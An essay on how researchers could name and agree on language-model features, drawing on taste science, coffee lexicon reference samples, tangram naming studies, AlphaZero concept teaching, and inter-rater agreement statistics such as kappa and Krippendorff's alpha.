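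The name umami comes from Japanese words for "delicious" and "taste", so it breaks the rule about liking. That matters little if people learn the word by tasting glutamate. Ikeda also turned glutamate into a seasoning, now known as monosodium glutamate (MSG), which put a reference sample for the word in many kitchens. People consume about five billion pounds of MSG a year, according to the magazine Distillations. Even so, umami took nearly a century to gain worldwide recognition.

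Whether umami is a basic taste is still disputed. Hartley, Liem and Keast (2019), in *Umami as an 'Alimentary' Taste*, accept that people have a receptor for glutamate and that maps of taste similarity place umami outside the four traditional tastes. But they deny that the experience is independent of other tastes. Umami and sweet receptors share a component, which may explain why people associate the two tastes. The word is still useful because people can agree on what glutamate tastes like without agreeing on how many basic tastes there are. Similarly, a panel could agree on when a feature fires before anyone knew whether it was a basic unit of the model.

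### Sorting first and naming afterwards

The taste of fat is a more recent case, and the experiments behind its name are a better model for work on features. *Oleogustus* (Running, Craig and Mattes, 2015) tested whether fatty acids, which fats release when they break down, have a taste of their own. People had no word for this taste, so the researchers asked them to sort samples instead of naming it.

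To remove clues other than taste, the researchers had participants wear nose clips and drink from opaque cups with lids, and they matched the thickness of the fatty samples to that of a plain one. Participants also had to pass a screening test by separating two cups containing linoleic acid from two plain cups, twice. Of 78 people, 53 passed.

In the first experiment, each participant received 15 samples, including four fatty acids of different lengths, a blank, and others that were sweet, salty, sour, bitter or umami. Participants sorted the cups into as many groups as they liked by the "quality or type" of the sensation. The instructions avoided the word "taste". Participants described each group in writing, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups until only two were left. The researchers excluded four people who had put the two cups of identical salt solution in different groups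 and one who had not tasted every sample, which left 48.

From the groupings, the researchers drew a map that places similar samples close together. They redrew it 500 times, each time with a random resample of the participants, so that each sample became a cloud of 500 points. Then they divided the map into 900 cells and calculated how far any two clouds overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{i=1}^{900} \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

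Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the two clouds that fall in cell $i$. The overlap ranges from 0%, when the clouds have no cell in common, to 100%, when they are identical. If one cloud is split evenly between cells 1 and 2 and the other between cells 2 and 3, the overlap is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}$, or 50%.

Oleic and linoleic acid, the two long-chain fatty acids, overlapped almost completely, but linoleic acid also overlapped heavily with quinine, which is bitter. Running's dissertation on the same work, *Human Sensitivity to and Qualitative Perception of Non-esterified Fatty Acids*, gives three possible reasons. Fatty acids and bitter substances might really taste alike, people might have lacked the words to distinguish them, or people might have grouped them because both are unpleasant.

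A second experiment, with 54 people, therefore left out the sweet, salty, sour and umami samples. The 12 cups held medium- and long-chain fatty acids, several bitter substances and two identical blanks. This let participants focus on differences among the unpleasant samples.

| Pair | Overlap in first experiment | Overlap in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Oleic and linoleic acid | 87.6% | 86.2% |
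| Linoleic acid and quinine | 70.5% | 4.4% to 5.8% |
| Linoleic acid and urea (bitter) | 40.2% | 5.9% to 20.2% |
| Two identical blanks | not tested | 85.6% |

The ranges cover a weaker and a stronger solution of each bitter substance. The blanks show how much overlap to expect from two identical samples, and the two long-chain acids reached that level. The bitter substances overlapped by an average of 34.4% with one another and only 8.4% with the long-chain acids, so shared unpleasantness or a lack of words probably explains much of the confusion in the first experiment.

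Low overlap alone doesn't prove that two samples have different tastes. The weaker urea solution and sucrose octaacetate, both bitter, overlapped by only 3.2%. The weak and strong urea solutions overlapped by 12.5%, which suggests that some people sorted by strength despite the instructions. The case for a separate taste therefore depends on the overall pattern, and it applies only to people who can detect linoleic acid, since the screening removed the others.

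The researchers proposed a name only after participants had sorted the samples. They rejected "fatty" because it suggests a texture and because the taste is unpleasant on its own, and coined "oleogustus" from Latin words for oil and taste. The name covers only long-chain fatty acids. Participants had grouped the short-chain acid with sour samples, and the medium-chain acid stood apart from everything else in the second experiment. A single name for the taste of all fatty acids would have hidden those differences.

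The new word has not settled whether the taste of fatty acids is a basic taste. Running and Mattes (2016), in *A Review of the Evidence Supporting the Taste of Non‐esterified Fatty Acids*, report that people differ widely in sensitivity to the taste and that its importance is not fully established. *Fat Sensation* (2017) states that there is considerable evidence for fatty-acid receptors on the tongue, but still counts five established tastes.

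Researchers could study a feature in the same order. They would give people unlabeled excerpts that activate several features and ask them to group the excerpts by what they have in common. Matching the excerpts for topic, length and spelling would serve the same purpose as the nose clips. Otherwise, people might group "coffee" with "coffin" because the words look alike. Two batches of excerpts from one feature would serve as the identical blanks and show how much agreement to expect.

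Obvious differences of subject could dominate the first sorting, much as sweet and salty did, so a second sorting should use only excerpts from the feature and its closest neighbors. People might then split some of the original groups. If they still put the feature's excerpts together but disagreed on how to describe the group, they would be recognizing a distinction they have no agreed word for, which would be a good reason to coin one.

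## Fixing what a term means with reference examples

A person who has never tasted linoleic acid can't learn what "oleogustus" means from its Latin roots, and a written definition wouldn't help much. Sensory panels get around this with reference standards, samples that other panels can buy or prepare. Each sample shows what a term means, and many come with a fixed score. People who name model features could use texts in the same way.

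### What a sample adds to a definition

The brewed-coffee lexicon defines "rubber" as a dark, heavy, slightly sharp and pungent smell associated with rubber. This definition helps little if you don't know the smell, and people who do know it may think of different things, such as car tires or erasers. So Chambers and colleagues also name a brand of rubber bands and score their smell at 5 on a scale from 0 (none) to 15 (extremely strong). Panelists in any laboratory can then smell the same thing. The table shows this entry and two others, with shortened definitions.

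| Term | Definition | Reference and score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber | A dark, heavy, slightly sharp smell associated with rubber | A&W rubber bands: 5.0 (smell) |
| Roasted | The brown character of food cooked with high, dry heat, without bitter or burnt notes | "Roasted coffee" from an aroma kit: 7.5 (smell)<br>Medium-roasted peanuts: 6.5 (flavor) |
| Bitter | The basic taste of a caffeine solution | Caffeine in water (flavor)<br>0.02%: 3.5<br>0.035%: 5.0<br>0.05%: 6.5<br>0.06%: 8.5<br>0.07%: 10.0<br>0.1%: 12.0 |

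Panelists who disagree about how bitter a coffee is can't settle it with a definition, but they can look for the two caffeine solutions whose bitterness it falls between. Each solution's score is the panel's judgment of its bitterness, not the amount of caffeine in it. The strongest solution has five times as much caffeine as the weakest, but its score is only about 3.4 times as high.

A reference sample can also mislead people about what a term means. The coffee panel first used a mixture of almonds and hazelnuts as the reference for "nutty", but the panelists often noticed a slightly rancid note in the hazelnuts. People who learned the term from that mixture might have thought "nutty" included rancidity, so the panel replaced the hazelnuts with walnuts. Whenever the panelists changed a reference, they reviewed the scores of the term's other references.

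Reference texts don't degrade, and researchers can copy them exactly. But every text has a topic, a length and a tone that may be unrelated to the feature. If all the examples came from court rulings, readers would reasonably conclude that the feature was about law.

### Where a term stops

One example can't fix a term's meaning, because any sample has many qualities. The coffee lexicon uses the smell of a single chemical, benzyl disulfide, as a reference for three terms, scoring it 4.5 for "burnt", 4.0 for "ashy" and 3.5 for "smoky". A panelist who had smelled only this chemical couldn't tell the three terms apart. The lexicon separates them with more references, such as over-roasted peanuts for "burnt", paper ashes for "ashy" and smoked almonds for "smoky".

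One example also can't show where a term stops applying. Medium-roasted peanuts are a reference for "roasted", dark-roasted peanuts for "dark roast" and over-roasted peanuts for "burnt". Someone who had tasted only the medium ones might well call all three "roasted". Tasting the other two would show them that "roasted" stops applying when bitter and burnt notes appear. Research on category learning has similarly found that people generally learn a loosely defined category better from varied examples than from a few similar ones.

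In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine described a more general version of the problem. A linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "animal" or "running". The linguist can easily test those possibilities by pointing to a running dog or a sleeping rabbit and asking whether it is gavagai. Quine also considered stranger meanings, such as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing cannot rule this meaning out, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to parts of a rabbit.

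The strange meanings matter less for naming features than they seem to. If two readers would give the same answer for every possible text, they use the name alike, whatever each of them has in mind. The practical difficulty is with ordinary meanings that the chosen examples happen not to separate. Suppose a latent fires on "coffee shop", and readers have thought of three descriptions:

| Text | Contains "coff" | About coffee | About hot drinks |
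|---|---|---|---|
| coffee shop | yes | yes | yes |
| coffin | yes | no | no |
| espresso | no | yes | yes |
| a pot of tea | no | no | yes |

The first text fits all three descriptions. If the latent also fires on "espresso" but not on "coffin" or "a pot of tea", only "about coffee" is left. However, "about coffee, except in recipes" fits the same four results. Each text gives one yes-or-no answer, so $m$ texts can distinguish at most $2^m$ descriptions, or 1,024 for ten texts. The number of possible descriptions is unlimited, so examples can narrow a term's meaning but never settle it.

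The most useful examples are therefore those that rule out descriptions people are likely to think of. "Coffin" is a near miss for the description "about coffee" because it resembles the positive examples in one respect but lacks what the term requires.

People can usually tell what someone is pointing out because they share expectations about what a speaker is likely to mean. In *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter (2004) describe an experiment in which a student handed people a photograph of a garden with four types of flowers and asked about the color of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people described it without asking which one the student meant, but only 15% described a flower when none stood out.

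In a second experiment, the photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then US president, next to his budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% of people answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man. When the student asked whether they had any idea at all who the man was, nobody answered "Reagan" and 20% answered "Stockman". People used the wording of the question to work out which man the student probably meant.

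Readers of a feature's examples can't rely on such expectations, because nobody chose the feature with them in mind. They will probably notice whatever stands out to people, and several may notice the same thing simply because they have similar backgrounds. Five people might agree that a set of texts is about betrayal when the feature actually tracks a phrase that all the texts contain. Researchers could expose the mistake by adding contrast cases, such as a text about betrayal that lacks the phrase and a cheerful text that includes it.

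### Names that work for two people

People can also settle on a name by talking. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave both students in a pair the same 12 shapes from the Chinese tangram puzzle, which had no established names. A screen separated the students. One, the director, had the shapes in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

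One director began by comparing a shape to a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per shape in the first round and 8 in the last. Matchers accepted the director's opening description without further discussion 18% of the time in the first round and 84% in the last. The pairs placed about 98% of the shapes correctly.

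The matchers helped make these names. When one director called a shape "the rabbit", the matcher hesitated, so the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down. In an earlier experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer (1964), speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could talk back.

Names made this way work less well for other people. In 1989, Schober and Clark compared matchers with overhearers, who heard the same conversations but couldn't take part. The overhearers understood less well, which Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite as confirmation that partners build up the meaning of a name together. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) describes overhearers as receiving only the product of that work. When something puzzles them, they can't ask about it and have to hope that the matcher does.

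So names that people settle on only by talking tend to make sense only to those people. Researchers who had discussed a feature for a month might all understand "the skater feature", but readers of their paper wouldn't know what it meant. The coffee panelists also reached their terms by talking, but they tied those terms to rubber bands and caffeine solutions, which strangers can use as references too.

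A feature name is harder to pin down with an example than a tangram name. "The ice skater" refers to one shape, so an outsider who saw the shape beside its name would know what the name meant. But a feature's name has to apply to texts nobody has read yet, so an outsider with one labeled example would still face Quine's problem.

### Chess concepts taught through positions

The most relevant evidence that people can learn a machine's concept from examples comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) searched for concepts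 that people don't already have.

They searched late layers, where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more ways than positions from grandmasters' games. A study of another chess model also suggests that late layers are a good place to look. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that that model's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

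AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with continuations it had rated lower. They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of activations and looked for a direction that separated the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

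Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the lower-rated continuation, and $T$ is the number of steps. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, so minimizing it favors directions that involve few neurons. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1) in the other, the direction (1, 0) separates them and ignores the second neuron. An all-zero direction would also satisfy the condition as written, so the search needs a further requirement, such as a minimum difference. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses.

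This method produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove those that were familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

The first filter tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. For each one, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the same direction separates the preferred continuation from a worse one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

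The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received three or four that the others didn't get. They first chose a move in about four positions per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

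| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but not on every concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The usual calculation for these 13 results gives at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero and makes the evidence much less decisive, though still encouraging.

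The study also had no control group of grandmasters. The later positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think the second is less likely with players this experienced. Their results with the earlier version of AlphaZero give some reason for concern, because training it on one concept's prototypes also improved its play in randomly chosen positions, and by more than training on random positions did. A control group could study positions from one concept and take the test on another.

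The study's main limitation for naming is that no two grandmasters learned the same concept. It therefore suggests that a person can learn an unnamed concept from examples, but it can't show whether two people would learn the same one. It also tested whether the grandmasters found the right move, not whether they could recognize the concept. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to describe. They summarize one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that for another it isn't clear what exactly the examples have in common.

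### A reference set for one feature

A reference set for a feature should include texts that activate it strongly, moderately and weakly, along with near misses that don't activate it. The table sketches a set for the hypothetical revised-expectation feature, here called "velm". The name and scores are invented, and a real set would contain full texts instead of summaries.

| Role | Text | Score |
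|---|---|---|
| Strong | A piece of music prepares its final chord, then moves to a different one | 13 |
| Strong | A late branch in a program reverses its result | 12 |
| Medium | An exception changes how a tax rule applies | 8 |
| Weak | A friend promises to come at six and arrives at seven | 3 |
| Near miss | A piece of music prepares its final chord and plays it | 0 |
| Near miss | A stranger walks in without warning | 0 |
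| Near miss from a similar feature | The soup was hot, but the bread was cold | 0 |

The two musical texts have the same subject, so readers can't explain the difference between them by topic. Each of the other subjects should have a similar pair. The example with the stranger tests whether surprise is enough without an earlier expectation. The sentence about soup activates a neighboring feature for contrasts and serves the same purpose as the text pairs in discrimination scoring.

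A small difference can reveal a lot, as one of the chess positions shows. AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen for it. The only lasting change was the position of Black's pawn, but White's later queen sacrifice works only if that pawn has moved. Otherwise White would be lost. Two texts that differ in one clause could be just as informative about a feature.

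The coffee lexicon has very few negative references. One of them is a weak citric acid solution, which scores 3.5 for flavor but 0 for smell. Coffee tasters can manage with so few because they have already smelled thousands of things that aren't rubbery. Readers new to "velm" have no such experience, so they need more examples of what the word excludes.

The coffee panelists had to agree on their scores, but researchers can calculate a feature's scores from its activations:

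$$\text{score} = 15 \times \frac{a}{a_{\text{anchor}}}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's highest activation in the text being scored, and $a_{\text{anchor}}$ is its highest activation in one published text that strongly activates it. If the anchor's activation is 30, a text with an activation of 12 scores 6. A fixed anchor is better than the highest activation found so far, because a larger search could find a higher one and change every score. Texts with activations above the anchor's can score 15.

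It isn't obvious how many examples a set needs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, found that about ten examples were often enough to find a concept's direction. The grandmasters studied only about four positions per concept, but they knew chess far better than most readers will know a feature's subject matter. Researchers could keep adding examples until readers stop improving on new texts. They could also try a set on a language model first, much as the chess researchers tried their concepts on an earlier AlphaZero. If the model learns nothing from the set, it probably needs more work, but people may still fail to learn from a set that helps the model.

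The reference set needs steering demonstrations to show what a feature does, because texts show only when it is active. Each demonstration should continue the same opening normally, with the feature amplified, and with it ablated. It should include several strengths, because a label can hold at one strength and fail at another. It should also include a random direction of the same size, so that readers can see what any disturbance of that size does to the writing. The demonstrations should be kept separate from the texts, since a feature may promote words quite unlike the texts that activate it.

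Schut and colleagues suggest that future learners could try moves of their own and see how AlphaZero responds. Readers could likewise edit a text and see how the feature's activation changes, which would give them something like the matcher's chance to ask questions. But readers who experimented alone might each form a different idea of the feature, so researchers should add the most informative edits to the shared set of examples.

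### What a taster perceives and a reader doesn't

The main weakness in the comparison between flavors and features is that readers don't perceive a feature's activity. A panelist who sips a caffeine solution tastes the bitterness itself, but someone who reads a reference text has only the text, a score and perhaps some steered output, and must infer what connects them.

The best reply is that sensory panels don't depend on shared sensations either. Researchers can't check whether caffeine tastes the same to two panelists, only whether the panelists give similar scores to the same samples. They can check readers of texts in the same way. The grandmasters never perceived AlphaZero's activations, but they matched its moves more often after studying its examples. Features have an advantage over flavors, because researchers can measure an activation and tell a reader when an answer is wrong. A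 coffee panel has no instrument that measures "woody", so it has to rely on its members' agreement.

This reply holds only if readers can notice some sign of the distinction in the texts or the steered output. Grandmasters have practiced seeing patterns on a chessboard for years, but a feature might depend on how the model splits words into tokens, or on small differences in word frequency across a long document. Readers might then do no better than chance on new texts. Or they might all rely on a visible cue that usually accompanies the real one, and agree closely on a name that is wrong. To catch this, researchers would have to test readers on texts where the cue is present but the feature is inactive, and on texts where the feature is active but the cue is absent.

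Instruments can sometimes make up for a missing sense. Nobody can feel radioactivity, but people use the word consistently because Geiger counters detect it and physicists can explain what the counters respond to. Researchers could also display a feature's activation beside every text and agree to call a text "velm" whenever the reading passed a threshold. Everyone would then use the word consistently, but unless someone could explain the readings, the word would only refer to the feature, and nobody would know what it meant.

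## Training panelists and measuring their agreement

A set of reference texts is useful only if the people who study it then apply the term to new texts in the same way. Sensory scientists don't assume this will happen, so they test candidates before training them, measure what the training achieved, and keep checking panelists for as long as they serve.

### How panels select and train people

The international standard for this work is ISO 8586. *Practice guide for sensory panel training* (2017), by a committee of the German Agricultural Society (DLG), explains how to apply the 2014 edition. The current edition, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), covers food, drinks, and home and personal care products.

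DLG advises panel leaders to train one and a half to two times as many people as they need. Candidates begin with short tests of basic ability:

| Test | What the candidate does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Studies a set of coded samples, then matches at least twice as many recoded samples to it | 80% correct |
| Finding a difference | Picks the odd cup out of three, where one or two hold plain water | Ideally, every answer correct |
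| Ranking | Puts samples of one substance in order of strength | At most one neighboring pair in the wrong order |
| Describing | Names 5 to 10 smells, with partial credit for a general description | Set by the panel leader (an older German standard required 70%) |

The matching test would suit a feature panel best because people can pass it without a shared vocabulary. Candidates could study excerpts that activate five features, then match new excerpts to the five sets. The features should be easy ones, such as those for cardinal numbers or nationalities, because someone who fails with these will probably not learn a harder one. Sensory panels also test for color blindness and for tastes or smells that a candidate can't detect. The equivalent for texts is missing background knowledge. For example, a person who can't read music may see no difference between two descriptions of a cadence.

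Panelists first learn to use a scale on substances dissolved in water, then try foods with several tastes at once. To practice building a vocabulary, they each write down their own terms, then discuss them until they agree on at least ten. They later work through 10 to 15 samples of one type of product. Readers could likewise start with simple samples, using pairs of short texts that differ in one clause, and then move on to ordinary web pages.

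Before the final selection, panelists who will score products assess three lots of about six samples in random order, if possible over several sessions. The leader may drop anyone whose scores vary widely, but should first check whether the samples or the test design caused this. Likewise, if nearly everyone on a feature panel fails, the problem is more likely to be the reference set of texts than the readers.

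Panelists can also drift, meaning that their use of a term or scale changes over time. DLG recommends regular feedback, refresher courses, comparisons with other laboratories, and performance checks about twice a year. Drift is easier to detect in a feature panel because a text and its activation stay the same from year to year. If a reader scores a text at 8 in January and 11 in June, the reader must have changed. But people remember sentences much better than they remember cups of coffee, so a reader may repeat an old answer. The leader should include some new texts with similar activations in each check.

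### Evidence that training works

In *Training Effects on Performance of Descriptive Panelists*, Chambers, Allison and Chambers (2004) tested panelists on tomato pasta sauces after 4, 60 and 120 hours of training. With more training, their scores varied less and they found more differences among the sauces. This supports long training, but doesn't show which part of it helped.

*Feedback calibration* (2007), published by the software company Compusense, describes a randomized trial of feedback. Sixteen inexperienced people attended ten two-hour basic sessions and were then randomly divided into two panels. Both panels evaluated the same 20 red wines with the same terms and scales. One panel discussed its performance at the end of each session, as panels conventionally do. Members of the other panel saw a graph of their performance immediately, while still in the tasting booth. A later Compusense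 case study, *Applying enhanced descriptive sensory analysis training* (2007), reports that panels with immediate feedback need fewer sessions to become as accurate and precise as well-trained conventional panels. Compusense sells the feedback system, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

The novices in this trial learned to match target scores from an experienced panel, so their accuracy meant only agreement with other people. A feature panel could avoid this limitation by using measured activations as its targets.

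*Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* (2007) found that quality-control experience with a specific product helped people tell samples apart more than broad experience describing many products. It attributed sensory learning to words and focused attention rather than to sharper perception. This is encouraging for feature panels, since readers can't perceive a feature's activity but can learn what to look for. The advantage of product-specific experience also suggests that training on one feature may not help much with an unrelated one.

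Published studies often leave out how they trained their panels. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* examined 179 trained panels described in 16 journals over 12 months. Only about 20% of the papers gave the length of the initial training, and about 12% had validated it. Researchers copying the method will therefore find few precedents for how many hours a task needs, and will have to train panelists until they stop improving on new texts.

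### Repeating, telling apart and agreeing

A companion standard, ISO 11132, separates three qualities of a good panel. According to BSI's *Sensory analysis* (2021), it measures whether panelists tell products apart, whether they agree with one another, and whether each gives similar scores when repeating a test. A panelist can have one of these qualities without the others. In this invented example, four readers score three texts twice on a scale from 0 to 15:

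| Reader | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 12, 12 |
| Q | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| R | 12, 12 | 7, 7 | 2, 2 |
| S | 2, 9 | 7, 12 | 12, 5 |

Q repeats every score exactly but doesn't tell the texts apart. R repeats the scores and tells the texts apart, but disagrees with P, perhaps because R uses the scale backward. S agrees with P at first and then gives quite different scores.

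Each problem needs a different remedy. Q may need examples with stronger contrasts, R may need only a reminder of which end of the scale is high, and S needs more practice or clearer texts. A single figure for the whole panel would hide these differences.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. For a rare feature, this can be very misleading. Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 texts fits the invented term "velm":

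| | B answers yes | B answers no |
|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | 8 | 5 |
| A answers no | 5 | 82 |

The readers agreed on 90 of the 100 texts, but most of those plainly aren't velm. Of the 18 texts that at least one reader called velm, they agreed on only 8.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Each reader answered yes to 13 texts and no to 87. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said yes 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time and no 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time. They would have agreed on about 77.4% of the texts without reading any of them. Kappa compares the agreement they actually reached, $p_o$, with this chance level, $p_e$:

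$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.774}{1 - 0.774} \approx 0.56$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Raw agreement looks better the rarer the feature is. If panelist A answers yes to one text in 100 and panelist B answers no to all of them, they agree 99% of the time, but their kappa is 0 and B may not know what the term means.

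Kappa also depends on how common the feature is in the test. Suppose the readers had again disagreed on 10 texts, 5 each way, but had both said yes to 45 texts and no to 45. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The higher kappa wouldn't mean that they understood the term better. Most panels will have to add positive examples, because 100 random texts may contain none. This makes kappas hard to compare between panels, so researchers should publish all four counts and state how they chose the texts.

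### More raters and finer scales

Kappa in its basic form is for two people who sort the same items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible and compares disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between answers about the same text. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. In the velm example, $D_o$ is 0.10. The readers gave 200 answers, 26 yes and 174 no. Two of these answers drawn at random differ with probability $2 \times 26 \times 174 / (200 \times 199) \approx 0.227$, which is $D_e$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.10/0.227$, or 0.56, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

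For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences among the texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{readers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The three terms in the ICC's denominator are the variance among texts, the variance among readers (some score everything higher than others), and the remaining variance, or error. Suppose one reader scores three texts at 2, 7 and 12, and another scores them at 5, 10 and 15. The variances are 25 for texts, 4.5 for readers and 0 for error, so the ICC is 25/29.5, or 0.85. A second version of the ICC leaves out the reader term and would be 1 here, because both readers put the same distances between the texts. The full version is better if a score of 10 has to mean the same thing to every reader,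 but the second is enough if only the order and spacing of the scores matter.

| Measure | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two people sort the same items into categories | Two readers answer yes or no for 100 texts |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people use categories, ranks or scores, and some answers may be missing | Twenty readers each judge part of a set of 500 texts |
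| Intraclass correlation | Two or more people give numerical scores | Five readers score every text from 0 to 15 |

All three measures drop when the items hardly differ. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people rate 209 recordings of conversations with a customer-support voice agent on five-point scales. For clarity of speech, alpha among the three was −0.15, yet an AI model's rating was within one point of their average for 90.9% of the recordings. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alpha to ratings bunched near the top of the scale (the average was 4.43) rather than to real disagreement. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the three people also used the scale differently. One person's average rating was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, and alpha counts that difference as disagreement.

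The same study shows how easily the choice of samples can inflate agreement. The researchers had deliberately damaged 57 of the 209 recordings, for example by adding noise. For audio clarity, the raters' rankings had an average correlation of 0.47 over the full set, but only 0.07 over the 152 undamaged conversations. Most of the agreement came from the damage, which all the raters could hear. Similarly, a feature panel tested only on the strongest activations and random web text could appear to share a concept when its members agree only on the obvious cases. Researchers should therefore report agreement on weak activations and near misses separately.

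### How an average can be reliable when individuals aren't

Averaging many people's scores cancels much of their individual error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If $r$ is the reliability of one person's scores, meaning the correlation expected between two such people, the average of $k$ people has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A reliability of 0.8 requires four people when $r = 0.5$ and 48 when $r = 0.077$. The formula assumes the people are about equally good and make independent errors.

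A real panel came close to this second case. In *TASTEBENCH*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods by consumers with no sensory training. The evaluations included ratings of how similar each product was to the meat or dairy product it imitates. Alpha was only 0.077. Two consumers put a pair of products in the same order 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

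The consumers' averages were much more stable. The typical consumer ordered 65.0% of pairs the same way as the average of all the others. The average of three consumers matched on 68.5% of pairs, and the average of five matched on 72.5%. Split-half reliability, which compares the averages from two halves of a panel, was 0.825. The researchers treat this as a rough ceiling on how well any model can predict the panel's rankings.

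The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.81, close to the 0.825 that Thomas and colleagues use as a ceiling on the share of pairs in the right order. This calculation uses alpha as the value of $r$ and assumes half a panel is about 50 people, since each product had at least 100 ratings. The comparison is only approximate, because the formula predicts a correlation, not a share of pairs.

This result is enough for a stable ranking of burgers, but it would be a problem for a vocabulary. A hundred readers who barely agreed could still produce a reliable average "velm" score for every text, yet two of them discussing velm would misunderstand each other much of the time. Researchers who want to show that people share a term should therefore report the agreement between individuals separately from the reliability of the average.

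By the same formula, if training raised the reliability of one reader's scores from 0.077 to 0.5, a panel of four could be as reliable as an untrained panel of 48. TasteBench tested only untrained people, so it can't show whether training would achieve this. Some of their disagreement may also have been legitimate, because people differ in which qualities make a burger seem like beef.

### Agreement about model features

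Two studies from 2026 measured agreement about SAE latents, although neither set out to test a shared vocabulary.

To check the automated scores in their comparison of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, Liu and colleagues had two researchers with SAE experience review the system's finished interpretations of 40 features. Neither reviewer saw the system's scores or the other's answers. They rated from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that each interpretation had captured the link between the feature's inputs and outputs, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. The two agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.826.

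They agreed less about what kind of link it was. For each feature, they chose one of three labels: the inputs and outputs express the same concept, they express different but connected concepts, or no connection has been established. They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though it counts as moderate on a widely used scale. This is also a reason for more caution about their main finding, that inputs and outputs differ in meaning for 70.7% of features, because it depends on the same three labels.

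Because the sample has only forty features, the approximate 95% intervals are wide: 0.64 to 1 for the kappa on passes and 0.38 to 0.78 for the kappa on labels. The researchers also chose features with low, middle and high scores. That was a sensible way to test the scoring, but a wide range of quality makes agreement easier, as with the damaged recordings. Above all, the reviewers judged interpretations that a machine had already written. They didn't write their own labels or use a label to predict where a feature would fire.

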